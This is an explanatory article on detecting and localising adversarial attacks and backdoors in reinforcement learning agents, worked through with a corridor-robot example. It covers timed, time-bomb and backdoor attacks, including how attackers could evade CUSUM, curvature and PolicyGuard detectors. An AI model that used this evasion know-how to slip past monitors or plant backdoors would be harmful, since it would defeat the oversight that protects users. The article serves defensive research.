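# Locating adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning agents and tracing how they cause failure

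## What does it mean to locate an attack on a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, a car or a game character, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Training usually produces a neural network that turns each new observation into an action, and the agent then runs on its own for hundreds or thousands of steps. An attacker can interfere with the training or with the run. Locating an attack means working out, from the record of a run, when the interference began, which inputs it touched, which of the agent's decisions it changed and which of those decisions caused the failure. Most of the difficulty arises because these events can happen at different steps, whereas in an attack on an image classifier they mostly coincide, since one altered picture leads to one wrong label.

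### The agent's loop

At time step $t$ the environment is in a true state $s_t$. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ of that state, such as a camera image or a position reading, which may be partial or noisy. Its policy $\pi(a \mid o)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ for an observation $o$, and the agent draws its action $a_t$ from those probabilities. The environment returns a reward $r_t$ and moves to the next state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. These transition probabilities are the environment's dynamics. A complete run is an episode, and the recorded sequence of observations, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The record often omits the true states, which makes failures harder to investigate.

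The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards from now on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The value function $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. Their difference is the advantage, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, which measures how much better or worse $a$ is than the policy's average in that state. If an attacker forces an action whose advantage is near zero, the agent loses almost no expected return, but forcing an action with a large negative advantage can make the agent lose the episode.

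All of these depend on the true state. An attacked agent that computes Q-values from a false observation gets values for a state it isn't in, so its confidence is poor evidence about whether a step went wrong.

### What an attacker can alter

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) divides each time step into four moments at which information passes between agent and environment. An attacker can interfere at any of them. Changing the state, say by moving an obstacle, affects the observation, the reward and the next state. Changing only the observation affects the world only through the agent's choice of action. Changing the action on its way to the motors affects the reward and the next state, but not the agent's observation or choice at that step. Changing the reward affects only the number that the agent receives.

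False rewards can greatly affect what an agent learns during training, but they matter little afterwards, since a fixed policy that takes only observations as input behaves the same whatever the reward. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by Sarkar and colleagues that tampers with the timing of rewards. It made the agent take the attacker's chosen actions in 75% of the targeted states.

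An attacker can also change the dynamics. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of a changed road surface under a self-driving car and a shifted mass distribution in a robot's body. They note that an attacker could alter observations through malware in the software that processes camera images, and actions through weaknesses in the Bluetooth link that carries commands to an actuator. The formal setting of *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows a worst-case attacker to act on any component, from the observations to the dynamics.

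Some attackers do not tamper with any of these channels. An opponent in a game can follow an adversarial policy, a way of acting that makes the victim fail even though the victim's sensor data are correct. Someone with access to training can plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input pattern or event (the trigger) activates it. If the agent is a language model, an attacker can use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model will read.

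Attackers also limit their manipulations to avoid detection. McMahan and colleagues represent this with a set of feasible manipulations at each moment. For example, the attacker might use only false images that look much like the true one. Tighter limits make the altered input harder to find in a record.

### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor, one cell per step, towards a charging bay on the left at cell 7. At each step it reads its position as two numbers, the distance along the corridor and the distance to the left of it. Its policy is to turn left when the first number is 7 and otherwise drive straight on. A side passage to the left of cell 4 ends in an open stairwell. An attacker adds 3 to the first number at steps 3 and 4 and then stops. The last column of the table holds scores from a hypothetical anomaly detector, which will be useful later.

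| Step | True position | Reading | Action | Action without the attack | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | straight on | straight on | 0.1 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | straight on | straight on | 0.2 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (6, 0) | straight on | straight on | 0.4 |
| 4 | (4, 0) | (7, 0) | turn left | straight on | 0.8 |
| 5 | (4, 1) | (4, 1) | straight on | straight on | 0.9 |
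| 6 | (4, 2) | (4, 2) | none: it falls | straight on | 0.6 |

The attack onset, the first time step at which the attacker altered anything, is step 3. Steps 3 and 4 are compromised steps, meaning steps with an altered input or an active trigger. The only compromised decision, an action that differs from the one the agent would have taken without the attack, is the turn at step 4. The failure comes at step 6, when the attacker has stopped and every reading is correct.

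At step 5, the robot has a correct reading and drives straight on, as it would have done at the same step of an undisturbed run, so the decision does not count as compromised. But the robot would have survived if it had reversed there. Step 5 is therefore a critical step, meaning a time step whose action strongly affects the outcome, whether or not anyone attacked it. A security engineer looking for the intruder needs to identify step 3, while an engineer trying to keep the robot out of stairwells may learn more from step 5.

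### Detection, localisation and causal attribution

Detection determines whether an attack occurred. Localisation identifies which steps and which inputs it affected. Causal attribution determines whether the attack, or a particular part of it, caused the failure.

*AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of labelled trajectories from language-model agents under prompt injection, scores detection and localisation separately. Each trajectory gets a single label for detection, while the localisation labels mark the step at which the injected text entered and the steps it corrupted. An attack that reached the agent but had no effect counts as a negative, as harmless runs do. By that rule, if the attacker had altered reading 3 and then given up, the robot's run would count as clean. This is sensible for finding out whether the agent was hijacked, but wrong for finding out whether an attacker is present.

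*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the system to fail. For the robot, this is step 4. The word "causes" implies a comparison with a run that did not take place. Restoring reading 4 makes the robot drive past the side passage, whereas restoring only reading 3 does not prevent the fall. Reading 3, though part of the attack, therefore plays no part in the fall.

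A method can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. The detection algorithm in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is guaranteed, under a condition on how much the defender knows relative to the attacker, to detect the attack and avoid false alarms with high probability as the observation time grows without bound. The guarantee is the same for any finite delay between the start of monitoring and the start of the attack, whether ten steps or ten thousand, so it doesn't help determine when the attack began.

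Conversely, someone could correctly blame step 4 without suspecting an attacker, since a faulty sensor would have caused the same fall. Much work on attribution concerns ordinary failures like this. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested automatic attribution on systems made of several language-model agents. The method that identified the responsible agent most often did so in 51 to 55% of cases, depending on the test condition, but it identified the responsible step in only 3.5 to 13.5%.

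The tasks also differ in how soon the attack must be located. Guo and Huang (2026) point out that SHINE, an earlier method, needs the complete episode before it can identify the steps at which a trigger was active. That is soon enough to investigate a failure afterwards, but too late to block an action. Their defence for agents with backdoors, *PolicyGuard*, scores each step as it arrives.

### Why sequence makes this hard

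Wu and colleagues note in their survey that an attack on an agent may take several steps to show its effects, which makes it harder to tell even whether the attack worked. The agent also influences its own later inputs, because every action changes the next state and therefore the next observation. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) gives this as a reason why detectors of unusual inputs from image classification cannot be applied directly to reinforcement learning.

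A detector like the robot's typically learns from clean runs and scores each new step by how unusual it looks. After the wrong turn, every step looks unusual. The reading (4, 1) is true, but no clean run entered the side passage, so it gets the highest score in the table, above both false readings.

Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors against nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. Several detectors recognised altered observations with high accuracy, while delayed observations and changes in how the environment responds to actions remained difficult. The good result on altered observations needs a caveat. The benchmark inserts them afterwards into a stored clean run, so the agent never acts on the false readings and no stretch of true but unfamiliar observations follows. A robot that has really turned left is a harder case. (For faults in actions and dynamics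 the benchmark does run the environment live, for exactly this reason.)

Earlier tests were even narrower. According to *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they used noise independent from one step to the next or changes with no pattern in time, such as altered gravity, and judged each step by its own score. The paper added disturbances correlated over time and a detector that uses features of the time series.

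Attacks are somewhat harder to locate when their effects are delayed, even with a very accurate method. *DriftNet* (2026), a neural network that finds injected instructions in the records of language-model agents, identified the exact point of injection in 98.7% of attacked test trajectories. The figure fell to 94.9% when harmless steps separated the injection from the one step it hijacked.

### Attacks that choose their moment

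Early attacks on deep reinforcement learning altered every observation in an episode. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked for a way to attack far fewer of them, partly because constant interference is easier to detect. An episode of $L$ steps offers $2^L$ ways to choose which steps to attack, and they gave up on an exact solution in favour of a rule of thumb. Their strategically timed attack computes the gap between the policy's most and least preferred actions,

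$$c(s_t) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s_t) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s_t),$$

and strikes only when the gap reaches a threshold $\beta$. A small gap means that the policy is nearly indifferent, so a changed action will probably cost little. For agents that output Q-values, the attacker first converts these into probabilities. At the chosen steps the attacker adds a faint perturbation to the image, computed so that the least preferred action becomes the preferred one.

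The paper's example comes from Pong, a video game of table tennis. At step 84, the agent needed to move its paddle up to meet the ball, but the perturbation changed its action from "up" to "down" and it missed. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far away, had no effect on the reward. Across five Atari games and two training algorithms, attacking an average of 25% of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them.

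A defender with access to the policy can compute the same gap to shortlist the steps where an attacker of this kind would have struck. But Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that the gap ignores the states that follow the current step. Their attacker predicts several steps ahead for each possible attack and strikes when the predicted course departs far enough from the undisturbed one. In their example from the driving simulator TORCS, where they measured the departure by the car's distance from the centre of the road, the attacker strikes at step 64 to cause damage at step 67. One attacked step was enough in TORCS, and two were enough in Pong and Breakout, so a detector has very few attacked steps to find.

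Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, deliberately lengthened the delay between a perturbation and its effect. Their attacker knows nothing about the agent's network or training and can only watch it play. They used 500 recorded episodes to train a network, of a type used in machine translation, to predict the agent's next ten actions, with 82 to 97% accuracy depending on the game. They then perturbed a single frame to change an action a chosen number of steps later, and left all later frames clean. They call this a time-bomb attack. They give the example of an autonomous truck full of explosive fuel that crashes five seconds after the interference, which gives the attacker time to get out of the way.

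The attack's success varied with the game and the way the agent had learned. It was consistently above 70% for all agents and games only when the attacker could change a pixel by more than 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a hundred times the limit of 0.007 that Lin and colleagues used. A frame altered that heavily should be easy to spot, so the experiment is better evidence that cause and effect can be far apart than that the cause can stay hidden.

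It also shows that a "changed decision" can mean two things. The perturbation sends the agent down a different path, and the targeted action changes because the agent is by then somewhere else. That action is compromised compared with the undisturbed run, but normal for the policy in that situation. The definition used for the robot compares against the undisturbed run, so a compromised decision can occur at a step that is not itself compromised. Frame memory makes the distinction even less clear. Lin and colleagues' agents took the last four images as one input, and if an agent stores those images itself, a single altered frame stays in its input for three more steps.

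Zhao and colleagues also found that their crafted perturbations lowered game scores hardly more than random noise of the same size, so a drop in reward is weak evidence of a deliberate attack. A steady reward is also weak evidence that nothing happened, because the detours that the time bomb caused often did little harm to the score. Their attacks weakened as an episode went on, and they suspect that their prediction network was encountering states absent from its training data, a problem that seems to affect attackers as well as detectors.

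### How to measure success

One of the usual measures of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector scores a random compromised step above a random clean one, and random guessing gives 0.5. The robot's table has two compromised steps and four clean ones, which makes eight pairs. Step 3 scores higher than clean steps 1 and 2, and step 4 scores higher than clean steps 1, 2 and 6. The compromised step therefore scores higher in five of the eight pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.625. Across seven games, Guo and Huang report average AUROCs of 0.856 for triggers placed in the observation and 0.859 for triggers formed by another agent's behaviour.

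AUROC is computed without an alarm threshold, but a working system needs one. Suppose the alarm sounds at any score above 0.5, as it does at steps 4, 5 and 6. Recall, the share of compromised steps that raise an alarm, is then one of two. The false-alarm rate, the share of clean steps that raise an alarm, is two of four. Detection delay, the number of steps between attack onset and the alarm, is one. The alarm at step 4 would come just in time to stop the turn if the system checks the score before it carries out the action.

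These numbers can be misleading when compromised steps are rare. If an attacker compromises two steps in a thousand-step episode, a false-alarm rate of 5% still produces about fifty false alarms, against at most two true ones. Lowering the threshold shortens the detection delay but produces more false alarms, and an attack that never triggers the alarm has no delay, so it can be left out of the average. Scores may also drift over a run for harmless reasons. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare the scores after the attack begins with clean scores from the same time steps, so that a detector gets no credit for a score that simply rises with time.

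Causal attribution needs a different measure, top-k accuracy, which is the share of failures for which the responsible step is among the k steps that a method ranks highest. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* calls this "step accuracy" when k = 1. If an engineer ranked the robot's steps by anomaly score, step 5 would come first and step 4, the responsible step, would come second, so the ranking would miss at k = 1 and succeed at k = 2. A larger k is useful when a person can inspect several steps, but the score means little without the length of the episode. In the robot's six-step episode, random guessing with k = 5 would find the wrong turn five times out of six.

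## When did the attack begin, and which time steps did it touch?

An agent's observations usually change in predictable ways. If the corridor robot was in cell 3 and drove straight on, its next reading should be close to cell 4. A defender can therefore predict the agent's observation at each step and compare it with the one the agent actually receives. This comparison can flag individual steps as suspicious during the run, and the first in a series of suspicious steps is an estimate of when the attack began.

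### Predicting the next frame

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, built such a test for agents that play video games. (Yen-Chen Lin, the first author, was also the first author of the paper on the strategically timed attack.) They trained a neural network to predict the current frame from the last few frames and the actions that the agent took. At each step the policy runs twice, once on the received frame $o_t$ and once on the predicted frame $\hat{o}_t$, and the detector adds up the differences between the two sets of action probabilities:

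$$D_t = \sum_a \left| \pi(a \mid \hat{o}_t) - \pi(a \mid o_t) \right|$$

The detector flags the frame if $D_t$ exceeds a threshold. Suppose a Pong agent would move its paddle up with probability 0.9 and down with probability 0.1 given the predicted frame, but the received frame reverses these probabilities. Then $D_t$ is 1.6, out of a possible 2. A faint perturbation can be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors in the predicted image, but it is meant to change the agent's action, so comparing action probabilities is a better way to detect it than comparing images.

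When the detector flags a frame, the agent acts on the predicted frame instead. This substitution matters more for an agent than for an image classifier, because a classifier can reject a suspicious picture, while an agent such as a robot arm in the middle of a movement still has to do something.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man, training the predictor on a million frames per game. They used three kinds of attack, each computed with full knowledge of the policy and limited to changing each pixel by at most 0.003. The simplest was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by the same small amount, in the direction that most damages the policy's choice. The other two search for a perturbation over many rounds. When half of all steps were attacked, the detector generally did better than three detectors from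 image classification, which classify each frame without using earlier ones.

The most direct evidence about timing comes from runs in which the attacker switched on and off every 200 frames. In the three games that Lin and colleagues plotted, $D_t$ rose during the attacked stretches and fell between them. Substitution also kept the agents' rewards high when the attacker targeted a large share of the steps, whereas choosing a random action at each flagged step did not. In Pong, a more accurate predictor detected attacks better, so the method suits predictable settings, such as games and controlled indoor robotics, better than a busy street.

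In these tests, Lin and colleagues counted an altered frame as a positive only if it changed the agent's action. This is reasonable, since including failed attacks could give a false picture of accuracy. But it means the method locates compromised decisions and may miss earlier steps at which the attacker was already active.

The corridor robot shows this and a second problem, which is that one false reading can corrupt the prediction used to check the next. Suppose the robot predicts each reading from the previous reading and action. At step 3 it predicts (3, 0) and the attacker supplies (6, 0), but the policy drives straight on for both, so $D_3$ is zero. At step 4 it predicts (7, 0) from the false reading. The attacker also supplies (7, 0), so $D_4$ is zero as well, and the robot turns towards the stairwell.

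Lin and colleagues anticipated contamination but expected little harm from it, because the attacker designs the perturbation to fool the policy, not the predictor. An attacker who wanted to fool both would have to start several steps earlier, which would make the attack easier to notice. But they tested only attackers who did not know about the defence, and named adaptive attackers as an open problem.

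In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021) reimplemented the defence from its description, with mixed results. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, FGSM reduced the undefended agent's average score to −21, and the prediction defence restored it to 21. They also tested universal perturbations, which an attacker computes beforehand and adds to frames regardless of their content. The defence raised the score to only about 0.5 against two of these and left it at −21 against a third. In Freeway, the defended agent scored 32 without an attack and between 21 and 26 under the universal perturbations.

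Contamination may be part of the reason. A fixed pattern appears in all the past frames the predictor takes as input, so the predictor could reproduce it in its predictions as if it were part of the scene. Tekgul and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they noted that the defence depends on the predictor's accuracy and the choice of threshold.

More recent work on world models, the learned simulations of the environment that some agents use to plan, gives further reason to doubt that predictors are hard to fool. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on such agents, treats a perturbed frame as a threat to the agent's running belief about its situation and to the futures it simulates, as well as to its current action. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), an attacker with full access to the model shifts its internal state towards that of a different situation, and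 the agent then plans from there. Neither paper tests Lin and colleagues' detector, but a defender can no longer safely assume that an attacker will leave the predictor alone.

### Adding up weak evidence

The corridor robot would do better with a second source of information that the attacker has not touched. Wheel odometry estimates how far a robot has moved by counting the turns of its wheels. Let $r_t$ be the standardised gap at step $t$, meaning the gap between the position reading and the odometry estimate, divided by the typical size of that gap in clean runs. Odometry is noisy, so a single large gap may mean nothing, but several in a row are suspicious. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence:

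$$S_t = \max(0, S_{t-1} + r_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

The constant $k$ is an allowance for ordinary noise. Gaps smaller than $k$ pull the total down, though never below zero, and gaps larger than $k$ push it up. The alarm sounds when the total exceeds a threshold $h$. With $k = 1$ and $h = 2.5$, the robot's run looks like this:

| Step | Gap $r_t$ | $r_t - k$ | Total $S_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |
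| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.7 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at reading 4, in time to stop the turn if the robot runs the check before it acts. To estimate the onset, the defender finds the last step before the alarm when the total was zero, step 2, and takes the next one. This gives step 3, which is the true onset. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the same backtracking rule to find where an attacker's text begins in a prompt to a language model.

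The estimate can be a few steps early or late. If noise had raised the clean gap at step 2 to 1.2, the total would have risen above zero one step early, and the estimated onset would be step 2. If the attacker had begun with a small shift, so that the gap at step 3 was only 0.9, the estimated onset would be step 4 or later.

The same total gives an estimate of when the attack ended. After step 4 the readings are correct and the gaps are small again, so the total falls, but it takes a few steps to reach zero. Its peak is therefore a better marker of the end than its return to zero. The steps from the estimated onset to the peak form the consecutive run with the largest sum of $r_t - k$, which for the robot is steps 3 and 4. The wrong turn disturbed the anomaly detector but doesn't disturb this calculation, because the odometry records the turn too and agrees with the true readings in the side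 passage.

### How long to wait

With the threshold at $h = 1$, the robot's alarm would sound at step 3, but any single clean reading with a gap above 2 would also set it off. With $h = 3$, the total never gets high enough, and the robot falls without a warning. The noise allowance involves a similar choice. *SafeDream* (2026), which applies CUSUM to conversations in which a user gradually manipulates a language model, sets the allowance at the average score in harmless conversations. A somewhat higher value gives fewer false alarms over a long run, because with the allowance at the average, random fluctuations will occasionally add up to a high total.

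*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the method to false statements by language models. It measures false alarms by the average run length, the mean number of clean steps before a false alarm. An average run length of 100 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1% per step. For a robot that takes ten steps a second, this is one false alarm every ten seconds.

If the defender knows how likely each observation is with and without the change, theory gives the price of fewer false alarms. The best score is then the log-likelihood ratio, $\log (p_1/p_0)$, where $p_0$ is the probability of the latest observation under normal conditions and $p_1$ its probability after the change. This score is negative on average before the change and positive afterwards, so it needs no separate allowance. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement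 Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection*, use two classical results about it. A threshold of $h = |\log \alpha|$ keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$, and for small $\alpha$ the worst-case expected delay is approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{|\log \alpha|}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1 \,\|\, p_0)}$$

The denominator, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount of evidence that each step provides after the change. If it is 0.5, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100 means a delay of about 9 steps, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 18. Doubling the delay makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, which is worthwhile when failures develop slowly. But the robot has only two steps between the first false reading and the stairwell passage's fatal second cell, so an alarm delayed by 18 steps would be useless.

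Alegre and colleagues apply this to changes such as wind and mechanical faults, where nobody is trying to avoid detection. In an attack, the defender rarely knows $p_1$. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) therefore uses a version without assumed probabilities, like the robot's. The agent's own behaviour also affects the delay, because some actions reveal a change sooner than others. A robot that stands still, for example, will learn nothing about a fault in its steering. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) defines the best policy for detection as the one under which the alarm comes fastest.

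An attacker who knows about the CUSUM rule can keep every gap just below $k$, and the total will stay near zero. Corrupting the comparison itself is another option. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) considers several sensors that report to one centre, and shows that an attacker who controls a single sensor can make the delay grow in proportion to the average run length, instead of its logarithm. One remedy is for the centre to ignore the first sensor's alarm and wait for a second. The robot has only two sources of position, so an attacker who alters both consistently removes the gap altogether. (Some attacks leave no discrepancy for any detector to find, a problem for a later section.)

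A defender can sometimes limit the harm without locating the attacked time steps. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) applies a related test to the outcomes of whole episodes. Even if the attacker adapts to past results, the number of excess failures before an alarm is bounded, and the bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

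Tekgul and colleagues' detector shows how accumulating evidence over many steps can make an attack easy to detect but hard to locate. It ignores the observations and records how often each action follows another. It learns the normal frequencies from 12 clean episodes and uses another 24 to set a threshold for how far an episode may depart from them. In Pong, it detected all five of their attacks without error. But the frequencies are unstable early in an episode, so in Pong the detector skips the first 400 steps and then checks for attacks over windows of 200 steps. It was less effective in Breakout, where an attacked agent often loses before the frequencies have settled. Tekgul and colleagues designed it for attackers who interfere throughout an episode, and they acknowledge that someone who attacks less often could escape detection.

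Sparse attacks are also hard to detect with CUSUM. An isolated gap of 2.6 raises the robot's total to 1.6, well short of the threshold, and clean readings then bring the total back to zero. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* extends its guarantee to attackers who strike at only a fraction of the steps, but again only as the observation time grows without bound. The attacks of Sun and colleagues needed one or two steps, so a defender has to judge each observation separately to catch them.

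### Testing the shape of the policy's loss

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, do this without any history. Their test relies on a trace that the attacker's own calculation leaves behind. Let $a^*$ be the policy's preferred action for the received observation $o$, and define the loss $J(o) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid o)$, which is low when the policy strongly prefers $a^*$. The detector takes a small step $\eta$ from the observation, in a direction based on the signs of the loss's gradient, and measures how far the loss departs from a straight-line forecast:

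$$\mathcal{L}(o) = J(o + \eta) - \left[ J(o) + \nabla J(o) \cdot \eta \right]$$

If the loss changed at a constant rate, $\mathcal{L}$ would be zero. A negative value means that the loss curves downwards.

To make a perturbation, an attacker typically searches near the true observation for a point where the policy strongly prefers a wrong action, meaning the loss for that action is low. The search is unlikely to stop where the loss still curves sharply downwards, because moving further would reduce the loss. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen prove that if the attacker reaches a local minimum of the loss plus a penalty for distance, and the penalty's curvature is at most $c$, then the loss cannot have a curvature below $-c$ in any direction. Clean observations don't come from such a search, since training adjusts the network's weights, not the observations. In the experiments, $\mathcal{L}$ was indeed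 negative for most clean observations and higher for attacked ones.

The defender calibrates the detector by computing the mean and standard deviation of $\mathcal{L}$ over a clean run, so they need no examples of attacks. The detector then flags any observation whose $\mathcal{L}$ is more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean. Each check requires one gradient and two evaluations of the policy, so the defender needs access to the network's parameters.

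Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested their detector against six attacks in seven Atari games, with the threshold set so that 1% of clean observations raised a false alarm. The detector found at least 99.4% of FGSM perturbations in every game. It found 71% to 99% of perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works, and 69% to 94% from a variant that changes fewer pixels. An older detector from image classification found at most 12% of the Carlini–Wagner perturbations.

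They also designed an attack against their own detector, in which the attacker minimises $\mathcal{L}$ as well. Perturbations that were harder to detect also changed fewer actions, so they looked for the least detectable attack that kept at least 90% of its effect on the agent's performance. Detection then fell to between 38% of altered frames in Seaquest and 85% in RoadRunner. This is a more serious test than Lin and colleagues attempted, and the result is respectable for detection from a single observation, but the detector missed most of the altered frames in Seaquest.

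The explanation assumes that the attacker searches around each observation, so the test may fail on attacks made without such a search, such as universal perturbations or adding 3 to a position reading. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen did not test universal perturbations or compare their method with next-frame prediction, so it is unclear which method would better locate Tekgul and colleagues' attacks. Backdoor triggers are an even harder case, because an attacker can choose the trigger first and then train the agent to respond to it.

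### PolicyGuard

Guo and Huang designed PolicyGuard for backdoor attacks. The defender cannot look inside the agent and knows nothing about the trigger, but has access to a clean environment, where the trigger never appears. PolicyGuard learns how the agent normally behaves there and scores each new time step by how unfamiliar it is.

First, the defender records 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps. A neural network turns each state-action pair into a list of numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, combines these lists into a summary $h_t$ of the episode up to step $t$. The final summary also yields a description of the whole episode.

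The defender then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. Guo and Huang took the model from EDGE, a method for explaining which steps matter to an agent's reward. The model predicts an episode's final reward from two components, one comparing individual steps and one comparing whole episodes, but PolicyGuard uses only the uncertainty. To keep the computation manageable, the model represents the clean data by a smaller set of learned reference points $Z$, called inducing points.

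The score of a step $x_t$ is the model's posterior variance, its remaining uncertainty after fitting the clean episodes:

$$U(x_t) = k(x_t, x_t) - k_{tZ} K_{ZZ}^{-1} k_{Zt} + k_{tZ} K_{ZZ}^{-1} \Sigma K_{ZZ}^{-1} k_{Zt}$$

Here $k$, the kernel, measures the similarity of two summaries and shrinks as they get farther apart. The vector $k_{tZ}$ and its transpose $k_{Zt}$ hold the similarities between the step and the reference points, and $K_{ZZ}$ holds those among the reference points. The first term is the uncertainty before the model has any data, and the second is the reduction that nearby reference points provide. The third adds some uncertainty back because the model's values at the reference points, whose covariance is $\Sigma$, are themselves uncertain. With one reference point, a starting variance of 1 and no third term, the score is $1 - k^2$. A step scores 0.22 at half the kernel's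 length scale from the reference point and 0.98 at twice the length scale.

The model needs complete episodes, but at step $t$ the rest of the episode has not happened yet. PolicyGuard therefore builds pseudo-trajectories by joining the real history up to step $t$ to the remaining steps of a recorded clean episode. It does this with many clean episodes, computes the variance at step $t$ for each, and averages the middle half of the results. Performance levelled off above about 64 pseudo-trajectories. Because the recurrent network runs forwards, the attached steps cannot change $h_t$ and affect only the component that compares whole episodes.

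### How well PolicyGuard works

Guo and Huang compared PolicyGuard with several other defences. STRIP, which comes from image classification, mixes an input with others and checks whether the network's output stays suspiciously constant. SCALE-UP checks whether the output stays constant when the pixel values increase. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger as an image pattern, while PolicyCleanse tries to reconstruct it as a sequence of an opponent's actions. SHINE needs the complete episode. Guo and Huang also tested hard-coded backdoors, in which a simple conditional rule outside the trained network switches the agent to a separate failing policy when the trigger appears. The table gives average AUROCs over three Atari games for triggers in the observation and over four two-player games for triggers formed by an opponent's behaviour.

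| Method | Trained backdoor, trigger in observation | Trained backdoor, trigger in behaviour | Hard-coded, trigger in observation | Hard-coded, trigger in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.900 | – | 0.482 | – |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | – | 0.476 | – |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| Neural Cleanse (for hard-coded backdoors, a variant called B3D) | 0.714 | – | 0.500 | – |
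| PolicyCleanse | – | 0.718 | – | 0.503 |

STRIP is clearly better at finding trained triggers in the observation, so a defender who can read the policy's action probabilities, as STRIP requires, should probably use it for those. PolicyGuard needs only states and actions, covers both kinds of trigger, and still works against hard-coded backdoors, where every other method except SHINE does no better than guessing. Guo and Huang explain that such backdoors bypass the learned parameters. This is why the methods that reconstruct triggers fail. STRIP may fail simply because mixing two images destroys the exact pattern that the hard-coded rule checks for.

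The test data make the task easier than it would be in use. Once a trigger appeared, it stayed until the end of the game, and Guo and Huang kept only the first four steps after it appeared. This cutoff was reasonable because the agents needed at least seven bad steps in a row to fail in the Atari games and ten in the two-player games, so an alarm within four could still prevent the failure. But the experiment gives little evidence about whether PolicyGuard can detect when a trigger has gone. The summary $h_t$ includes the earlier steps, so a brief trigger might keep the score high after it disappears.

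Guo and Huang also tried to evade their own detector. In two of the two-player games, they weakened the backdoor's harmful actions until the variance matched normal play, then trained agents to perform them in response to a trigger. The backdoor did not work at the usual poisoning rate of 20%. It worked only above 40%, but then the agent played much worse without the trigger and the variance again rose well above normal. In Breakout, they optimised a visual trigger to minimise the variance, but a refitted PolicyGuard still reached an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.869 for the ordinary trigger.

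These results are encouraging, but the two-player test relies on mild backdoors being hard to train into the agent. A hard-coded backdoor needs no training, so an attacker could write mild actions directly into the failing policy. Guo and Huang do not report this combination, and it is unclear whether such actions would still make the agent lose.

### What the detection theorem assumes

Guo and Huang support the method with a theorem that triggered steps have a higher expected score than clean ones. The half of the argument that concerns clean steps is fairly secure. With enough clean episodes, any new clean step will have many close neighbours in the data, and a bound from earlier work on Gaussian processes then implies that its variance approaches zero.

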